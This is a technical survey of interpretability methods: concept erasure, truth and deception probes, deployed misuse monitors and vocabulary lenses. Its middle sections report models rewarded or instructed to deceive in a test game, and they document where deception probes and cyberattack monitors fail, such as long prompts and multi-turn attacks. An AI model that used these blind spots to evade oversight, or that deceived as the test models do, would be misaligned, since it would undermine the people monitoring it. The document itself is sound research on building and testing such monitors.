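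A second control tested whether the erasure had removed more than the property. Elazar and colleagues attached the correct label to each erased activation, retrained the output layer and measured word accuracy again. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, which suggests that the missing label could account for the damage. For grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so INLP must have destroyed other information too, as expected when it erases 738 directions from a vector with 768 entries.

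Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties, and the comparison with random directions held up only for coarse parts of speech. For fine parts of speech, INLP needed 765 directions this time. Word accuracy was 14.6% after the targeted erasure and 4.9% after the random one, so the random erasure did more harm. The order also reversed for grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the change mostly to random factors in INLP, such as the probes' initial weights, which affect how many rounds it runs.

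### Probes that rely on the wrong feature

Even a single round of INLP can go wrong. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use unrelated features when the right ones would give perfect accuracy. Their illustration involves activations with two entries, where g depends only on a person's gender and m only on their profession. Here is a version with four people:

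| Person | Gender | Profession | (g, m) before | (g, m) after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | woman | doctor | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| B | woman | lawyer | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| C | man | lawyer | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| D | man | doctor | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The sign of g gives everyone's gender, and m has no overall relation to gender. But a max-margin probe is trained to put its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. With g alone, the nearest points, A and C, would be 1 unit from the boundary. Giving g and m equal weight increases that distance to 1.41, because m happens to have the same sign as g for those two people. Training therefore produces the slanted direction, and INLP erases it.

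This leaves the gender of B and D as easy to read as before, but A and C are now identical, so their professions can no longer be read. A classifier that reads profession from m, and did not use gender before, now fails on A and C. Its output also depends on gender, because the new value of m is (m − g)/2. A second round of removal would erase all remaining information about gender and profession.

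Kumar and colleagues assume that separate entries encode the property and the main task, and that the property's entries are enough to separate its classes. The probe will also give weight to the task's entries if they can separate the classes among the points nearest to the ideal boundary. When the property occupies a single entry, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The proof covers max-margin probes, but under mild conditions logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if trained for long enough.

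To see whether this matters in practice, they trained classifiers that could not have learned to use a property, because it had the same value in every training example. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Erasing the property should not have reduced the classifiers' accuracy. But whenever the property was correlated with the task in the data used for the erasure, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier's accuracy to chance. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. Amnesic probing would have led to the false conclusion that all three classifiers used the property. Comparing the results with the removal of random directions would probably not have revealed the error, because few random directions coincide with the features that the task needs.

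Stopping INLP early isn't a safe remedy. On an artificial task, Kumar and colleagues stopped it when the classifier's accuracy first dropped. Changing the property in the input text then moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before the erasure.

### Erasing differences between averages

Mean projection erases the difference between two groups' average activations, without training a probe. In the four-person example, the average is (2, 0) for the women and (−2, 0) for the men, so the difference lies entirely along g. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one such projection hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the rest of the space less.

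Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how to do this with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by average squared distance. For two classes, their formula reduces to

h ← h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. (This form assumes that Σ has an inverse.) Every activation moves along δ, by an amount that depends on how strongly it resembles one class or the other. Afterwards the averages are equal. A property with k classes costs at most k − 1 dimensions.

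If every class has the same average activation, no linear probe can do better than a constant probe, which ignores the activation, under any convex loss, including the usual cross-entropy. A linear probe's average score over the examples in a class equals its score on their average activation, so every class gets the same average score. Because the loss is convex, replacing the varied scores with their average cannot increase the expected loss. Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse, that some linear probe beats the constant one if the averages differ.

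The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear functions, and the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear. Suppose one class consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, but a small network could separate the classes by checking whether the signs agree. Information can also survive within a subgroup. In this example, the second entry identifies the class among points whose first entry is 1. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about LEACE and adds that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class averages are equal. If nine members of one class score 1, the tenth scores −9, and every member of the other class scores 0, the averages are equal, but a random member of the first class outranks one of the second 90% of the time.

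Removing a feature can still change others that are correlated with it. In the four-person example, mean projection and LEACE both leave m unchanged. But if most of the women were doctors and most of the men lawyers, the average of m would also differ between the genders, and any method that equalised the averages would have to change m.

These methods still made amnesic probing much more convincing. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiments, erasing fine parts of speech with LEACE removed 45 directions and lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 71.0%, while random erasure left it at 94.0%. For coarse parts of speech, LEACE lowered accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 21 for INLP in the same study. Restoring the labels raised accuracy to above 96% for all three properties.

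"Equal size" in this comparison means that both erasures remove the same number of directions, though they may change the activations by different amounts. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues hid the words from BERT and erased fine-grained part-of-speech information with LEACE, the average cosine similarity between the old and new activations was 0.86, compared with 0.97 for random erasure. Some of the extra harm may therefore come from LEACE changing the activations more.

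Erasure methods that offer the same guarantee can raise a model's loss by different amounts. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that also equalises the averages. Random erasure left it at 0.69. In Pythia 6.9B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 expected from predicting with token frequencies alone. A model that had lost only grammatical information should not do worse than that baseline, so the erasure probably disrupted other computations too.

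### Changing a property instead of erasing it

Every noun in an English sentence is singular or plural, so erasing grammatical number creates an activation that corresponds to no possible sentence, which makes the result harder to interpret. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared erasure with switching the property to its other value. It used separately trained probes to score each method from 0 to 1 on how fully it changed the number of a sentence's subject and how well it preserved the number of a nearby noun. In BERT's final layer, the erasure method INLP scored 0.33 for change and 0.78 for preservation. A method that used the same kind of probes to push activations to the opposite side of the boundary scored 1.00 and 0.72. INLP's low score for change may partly reflect the test, because the scoring probes were not trained on activations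 without number.

Naturalistic causal probing changes the input sentence instead of the model's activations. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that changes the gender or number of a noun in a Spanish sentence and adjusts the words that agree with it. For example, it changes "El programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) to "la programadora talentosa" and leaves the rest of the sentence the same. A native speaker judged 73 of 100 sampled results correct.

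Probes that predicted gender from whole-sentence activations were more than 90% accurate on the original sentences, but only about 60% accurate on data that included the altered ones. They had evidently relied largely on words that tend to accompany one gender, a shortcut that can cause an erasure to remove the wrong information. The altered sentences can also show how a noun's gender affects a model's predictions. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, gave "hermosa" (beautiful) a higher probability after feminine nouns and "racional" (rational) a higher probability after masculine ones. But changing the sentence changes every activation that depends on it, so researchers can't tell from this experiment which of those activations the model uses.

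### Splitting a truth probe into features

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the parts of the activation most closely aligned with it may not cause the effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly. Their probe was a single direction that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 16,384.

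Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in them. The top 100 of each ranking had only 12 features in common. Shared features ranked high on both lists, and probe-only features ranked high only on the first. They then subtracted sets of features from the activations and counted how many answers flipped. With 23 features per set and five repetitions, removing shared features flipped 10.5% of answers, probe-only features 5.9% and random features 1.0%. On statements not used in the ranking, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, so the gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower.

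They also compared other ways of choosing 16 features:

| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Features chosen to reproduce the probe's readings | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

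Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1%. The first row of the table qualifies the paper's title, because removing only the features that produced the probe's readings had nearly as much effect. Tiwari and colleagues chose those features using the probe and the strength of each feature in real activations, without any information about the model's output. Alignment alone was a poor guide because it ignores how active a feature is.

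When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features and tested the model on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features push the model toward answering "True", so removing them did not make it more honest. The study covers one layer of one model. A second case, a probe for code that cheats on its tests, failed a preliminary check because the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal.

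### Interpreting null and positive results

If erasing a property does not affect an output, the safest conclusion is that the model did not need the property's linearly readable form at that layer to produce that output. The model may have used the property earlier. Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer was harmless, but when Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and erased the boundaries from middle layers, accuracy fell by more than it did after random erasure. Later layers can also rebuild what an experiment removes. With the words visible, erasing coarse parts of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only about 6 to 13 points. A null result is more persuasive if the researchers check that neither linear nor nonlinear probes can recover the property at any point between the erasure and the output.

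A positive result shows that the model relied on something in the erased directions, which may be the property or a feature correlated with it. The kind of error the model makes can help distinguish the two. When the words were hidden from BERT, erasing coarse parts of speech lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, while accuracy was 84% after random erasure. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number that BERT replaced with a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982. Losing the distinction between parts of speech should cause this kind of mistake, but there is no particular reason to expect it from general damage.

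Kumar and colleagues recommend also applying the same erasure to a model known not to use the property. If that model gets worse too, the original result isn't evidence that the original model uses the property.

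## Tests of probes on new data and in deployed systems

When a company uses a probe as a monitor, users send requests unlike those in the training data, and a probe that made no mistakes in testing can fail on them. A common reason is that two properties coincided in the training data.

### Properties that coincide in training

Suppose that we want a probe for whether an assistant's statement is true. We train it on 1,000 statements from conversations in which the user already knows the facts, so true statements agree with the user and false ones contradict the user:

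| | Agrees with the user | Contradicts the user |
|---|---|---|
| True | 500 | 0 |
| False | 0 | 500 |

Every example has the same label for "true" as for "agrees with the user", so training on either property produces the same probe. Testing on held-out conversations doesn't show which property the probe detects, because the two labels match there too.

How the probe labels statements from the empty cells depends on how the model stores the two properties. Suppose activations have two entries. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 3 for agreement and −3 for contradiction. The training examples are then all (1, 3) or (−1, −3). A linear probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights learns weights in the ratio 1 to 3. With weights of 1 and 3, a true statement that contradicts the user (1, −3) scores 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8, so the probe labels it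 false. A false statement that agrees with the user scores 8, so the probe labels it true. The probe therefore mislabels every statement in the empty cells, although it labels every statement in the filled cells correctly.

If we add equal numbers of examples to the empty cells, agreement no longer predicts the label, and training drives the second weight to zero.

### The dispute over truth probes

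Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones did badly on negated statements. The probes may have partly learned to detect familiar associations. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both contain the same association, but only the first is true. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, cites a later result by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that supports the general idea that such probes learn something besides truth. A direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a second direction that depends on whether the statement is negated, and adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

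Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to detect truth without labels. It uses pairs of contradictory answers to the same question and requires only that the probe confidently accept one and reject the other. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy this requirement as well as truth does. In the paper's experiments, unsupervised probes tended to find whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. For example, when the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, a probe could predict Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

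Even if these probes detect only a correlate of truth, they can still be informative. Yetman points out that smoke carries information about fire and can stand in for it when someone decides whether to send firefighters. Similarly, if users are right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, a probe that detects only agreement with the user will judge 90% of the assistant's answers correctly. But it will be wrong whenever the user is mistaken, which is when we would most want to catch an assistant that flatters its users.

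### A game in which truth and the expected answer come apart

Jayabahu built a task that can separate these properties. A system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user then asks for it, claiming to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, and their meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

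The true bit and the expected answer are always the same in ally trials and always opposite in rival trials, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be measuring either one. When Jayabahu scored such a probe on rival trials, its AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the expected answer had to add up to 1. An AUROC near 0 for truth means the probe ranks the trials almost perfectly, but in reverse.

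These are the AUROCs for truth on rival trials, measured at the final layer:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, other training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
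| Mistral 7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was, and their probes did not reverse.

The second column of AUROCs shows that a linear probe could still recover the truth from the deceptive models, so the first column alone doesn't show that they had hidden or discarded it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels, because the mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the bit, so the mixed probe may only be detecting a stored copy of the prompt.

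To test that possibility, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the result of a computation. But mixed training did not produce a general truth detector. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the stated-bit task unchanged to the inferred-bit task, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on a reward-trained Gemma model, although a newly trained probe reached 1.000.

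In a simpler test, two probes with perfect accuracy on familiar kinds of trial also differed widely on another kind. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 differently worded system prompts and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each. These probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A fixed probe, trained on one reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For one prompt, both probes were 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Researchers who compare models or prompts should therefore report a fixed probe's results alongside those of retrained probes, because differences in score may come from the probes rather than the models or prompts.

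The causal tests gave weak results. Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations, at strengths up to 1.35 times the typical length of the residual stream vector, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In the instructed Gemma model, on trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% when steering along the mixed probe's direction. It ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-only direction, although the ally-only probe was worse at detecting truth. Even a large effect would have been ambiguous, because adding the same vector on every trial might only push the model toward answering "1".

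### Deception probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. On new examples of strategic deception, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, a probe detected 95 to 99% of deceptive responses.

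Whether a false-positive rate of 1% is low enough depends on how common deception is. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare deception is, so it doesn't measure what fraction of alarms are genuine.

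Later studies found much lower scores when the conditions changed. Jayabahu, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained four models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, without optimising against the probe. The average AUC on data from other domains fell to 0.376, with a wide spread. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported 0.374 for models prompted to deceive. They also compared about 2,000 probes and traced 70.6% of the variance in AUROC to the pair of instructions used for training. Sachin Kumar (2026) attributed failures to too narrow a range of styles in the training data, and fixed them by using more varied styles.

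Some of these low scores may have the same cause as the reversed probes in Jayabahu's game, but Jayabahu did not repeat the earlier experiments. The averages below 0.5 suggest that reversed outputs are part of the problem, since a probe that had only lost the signal would score about 0.5.

Training probes on contrasting instructions has a further weakness. The label records whether the instruction was deceptive, which matches whether the model lied only if the model always obeys. Jayabahu trained such probes and applied them to text that stated no answer, and they still distinguished the two instructions. A probe can therefore score highly in this kind of test by detecting an instruction to lie, even when the model doesn't lie.

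### Monitors for misuse

AI companies have begun using probes on live traffic, mostly to detect dangerous requests. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to monitor Claude's internal activity as it generates responses. In April, Anthropic described probes for three kinds of cybersecurity activity in Claude Mythos Preview: uses that are almost never benign, such as developing computer worms; risky uses with some benign purposes, such as writing exploits; and common uses with some potential for harm, such as finding vulnerabilities. The probes did not block anything, because only vetted partners had access to the model.

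*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such probes fail. The team trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, but the error rates below are for research versions. The long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code, and none of the four probes below was trained on long prompts.

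| Classifier | False alarms, short coding requests | False alarms, long coding requests | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
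| Attention probe, highest-scoring window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens hides a short harmful passage in a long prompt. If a probe scores each harmful token 10 and every other token −1, a 100-token prompt with 50 harmful tokens averages 4.5. The average falls to almost exactly −1 if the same 50 tokens are in a 900,000-token prompt.

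Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a harmless 100-token prompt triggers a false alarm about 0.1% of the time. A harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens contains about nine such tokens and will almost always trigger one. The probe in the fourth row averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so an isolated high score matters less.

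An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, missing only 1.3% of long attacks. But the training cost 22 times as much, and the probe still missed 29% of attacks that developed over several turns.

These rates also depend on each probe's threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of errors, counting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much as missed attacks. Harmless questions about cybersecurity were harder to classify. The probe in the fourth row flagged 6.7% of the short ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%.

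### Using a probe as the first stage

Running a probe takes very little compute because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion.

A system at Anthropic is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange while Claude is writing, and it smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination worked better than either part alone in offline tests,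 apparently because the two make different mistakes.

Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe passed on were flagged. At this threshold the probe is too imprecise to decide alone what to flag, but it lets the system skip the more computationally intensive classifier for nearly 95% of the traffic. The system needed 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

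The flag rate does not measure how many flags were correct. In offline tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. They also tested about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract weapons information, of which roughly 1.4% succeeded without setting off the best probe. They cut those conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the result is little evidence of how the probe would perform on the very long prompts that caused problems at Google.

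Google's experiments also provide some evidence for using two stages. One combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although most of the systems' uncertainty ranges overlap.

Anthropic's newer models use the same arrangement. In Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the first stage screens internal activations and a second classifier makes the final decision on cybersecurity requests, according to SC Media. At launch, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" sent the user to a weaker model. Anthropic had knowingly accepted many false positives in biology because it considered the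 possible misuse catastrophic. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but acknowledged that the classifiers still blocked some benign uses. None of these figures separates the probe's errors from those of the later stage, so we can't tell whether the probe caused the error on the protein question.

### Does a detector need an explanation?

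Correlational evidence can be enough for detection. A probe that catches most dangerous requests and rarely flags harmless ones, on data that resemble real traffic, is useful even if it detects only phrasing that malicious users prefer. A company can't use a probe's high selectivity to predict how many attacks it will miss.

The evidence has to match how the company will use the alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites work showing that a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content, and treats the loss of accuracy after a model update as a separate problem. It also cites an accurate critic, with an AUROC of 0.94, that could lower an agent's success rate once its warnings led to interventions.

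Developers can check a misuse monitor largely by testing it. Experts can read a request and decide whether it asks for a cyberattack, so developers can find the monitor's mistakes, collect the kinds of examples missing from its training data and retrain it. This is much harder for deception, because a lie can look exactly like an honest statement. As Jayabahu notes, developers may also have no labelled examples of deception from a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving. They can't add the missing kinds of examples if they can't tell which examples are deceptive. Good results on staged deception are therefore much weaker evidence about a deployed model than good results on misuse are.

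Causal knowledge might eventually help close this gap. If researchers knew which internal steps a model must go through to deceive, they would have a reason to expect a detector of those steps to work in untested situations. Finding an intervention that shifts the output does not show which steps are necessary for deception. In Jayabahu's game, choosing the probe whose direction had the greater effect on the instructed model's answers would have selected the one that read the truth backwards.

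An alarm also supports a narrower conclusion than its name may suggest. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be something the model treats as true, as a goal, or as an assumption for the sake of argument. A probe's score does not distinguish these cases, although monitors that translate activations into text, such as the one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), might provide more information. The ambiguity matters a great deal if someone offers the alarm as proof that a model intended to deceive, but does little harm if the alarm only sends a conversation to a second classifier.

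## Comparisons of vocabulary readings with what the model goes on to say

Researchers can test a vocabulary projection without labelling any examples by comparing it with the words the model goes on to produce. If the two differ, the projection may be inaccurate, or it may correctly show an intermediate result that later layers change.

### When layers use different coordinates

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at an earlier layer as at the end. Suppose that activations have two entries and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, whose rows in the unembedding matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the activation after some middle layer is h = (1, 0), the logit lens without normalisation gives A a score of 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and B a score of 0, so its top token is A.

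If the remaining layers then rotate the vector by 90 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the final scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, and the model outputs B. The layers can do this even though they only add to the vector, because (1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (0, 1).

If the remaining layers rotate every activation in this way, the middle layer stores B along the direction that the output uses for A. The lens therefore mislabels B as A, and we can correct the reading by applying the same rotation before the unembedding matrix.

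The same numbers also fit a different case. Suppose A is "Mars", B is "red", and the prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. If the model works out the planet first and then its colour, "Mars" is an accurate reading of the middle layer, and applying the rotation would hide the intermediate step. We can't distinguish the two cases from a single prompt. We need to know what the same direction leads to on other prompts, such as one that asks for the planet's name.

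### Bias in the logit lens

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it unreliable on several later models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In the running example, the lens would then show "to" at the last position instead of a plausible next word.

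They also measured bias by averaging each token's probability over many positions in a large body of text. A lens can be wrong about individual predictions and still match the model's final output on these averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens differed from the final output by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. This means that the lens gave tokens the model often predicts roughly a sixteenth to a thirty-second of the probability the model gave them. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

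Because a lens's bias can vary by layer, it is risky to interpret a change in its readings across layers as a change in the model's prediction. If the lens gives "the" too low a probability at layer 10 on every input, and this bias disappears by the last layer, "the" will seem to become more likely whatever the text is about.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues added an offset b_l to the tuned lens because later layers may add a similar vector on every input, a vector that the logit lens leaves out. The matrix W_l corrects for directions that change from layer to layer.

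Training begins with a matrix that leaves h_l unchanged, which makes the tuned lens identical to the logit lens. It then adjusts W_l and b_l to reduce the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities p and the lens's probabilities p_l:

loss = Σ p(v) log[p(v) / p_l(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The loss is zero if the lens matches the final output exactly. The model stays fixed during training. Belrose and colleagues trained the lens for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. It was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token much better.

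"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" argues that training a lens to match the model's own output, rather than a set of correct labels, avoids a common problem with probes, because the training doesn't reward the lens for learning information that the model lacks. But the lens can still learn to predict what later layers will compute.

Suppose one entry of h_l is 1 when the model detects salt and 0 otherwise, and later layers convert this entry into a score of 1 for "salt". In the same texts, an attention head in a later layer brings in "pepper" from another position and gives it a score of 2. If salt and pepper always occur together in the training texts, the tuned lens can learn to convert the salt entry into a high score for "pepper". The lens then predicts the output correctly, although h_l contains nothing about pepper yet.

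### Evidence that the tuned lens predicts ahead

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported behaviour of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a prompt that leads from Mars to "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" sometimes appeared lower in its list, but likely outputs crowded it out. The logit lens showed uninterpretable word fragments at first, then "Mars" in later layers.

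In roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the tuned lens's offset, which is the same for every input. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the offset, the two lenses gave almost identical readings. So in these layers the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens without extracting anything more from the activation.

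*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) interprets early readings of the tuned lens differently, as reflecting the information in early layers rather than an effect of the lens's training. In the open models it covers, the tuned lens mostly ranked common tokens first in early layers, while the logit lens mostly showed tokens outside the thousand most common. The researchers trained new lenses in which common tokens had a different influence on the updates, to check whether training had caused the tuned lens's preference for them, and the results did not change.

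That control doesn't rule out an offset that is the same for every input. If an early activation contains little information about the next token, the best prediction from it is close to the overall frequency of each token, which an offset alone can supply. Comparing the readings with and without the offset would test this more directly.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens in the same paper. It is based on what an activation causes rather than on what tends to accompany it. The procedure for a layer l is as follows:

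1. Run a prompt through the model and save h_l at every position.
2. Choose one entry of the final residual stream. Use backpropagation, the method that computes gradients during training, to find how a small change in each entry of h_l would affect the chosen entry at the same position and at all later ones. Repeat this for every entry of the final residual stream. The resulting table of sensitivities is called a Jacobian matrix.
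3. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by the averaged matrix, then apply the usual normalisation and unembedding.

In symbols,

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

In the salt example, a small change to the salt entry alters the score of "salt" but not of "pepper", because the attention head fetches "pepper" from elsewhere. The Jacobian lens therefore shows "salt".

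The averaging helps with the other ambiguity. If later layers rotate (1, 0) into (0, 1) on every prompt, the average does the same and the lens correctly shows B. But if they turn "Mars" into "red" on only 5 of 100 prompts and leave it as "Mars" on the rest, the average turns (1, 0) into (0.95, 0.05), so the lens shows "Mars" even when the model is about to output "red".

*J-Space* (2026) applies the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. The Jacobian lens readings then shift to body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

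The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they converge on the next token. Barez and colleagues put the most informative range at about 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The benchmark against the other lenses

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. Each concept was a single-token word that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted next token. The sets covered questions that need two facts, questions in other languages, arithmetic, misspelled words, rhyming couplets and passages that suggest an unnamed concept. They counted a concept as recovered at k if the word was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer.

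The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the two-fact questions and the unnamed concepts, and large on the other four. The tuned lens did worst overall. It recovered almost nothing from the couplets and the passages about unnamed concepts, where the next token was a line break or a full stop.

They also tested whether each lens's directions affect the model's output. On two-fact questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Belrose and colleagues had already found that the directions most important to the tuned lens tend to have an unusually large effect on the model, but the later comparison suggests that the tuned lens's directions are not the best ones for an intermediate concept.

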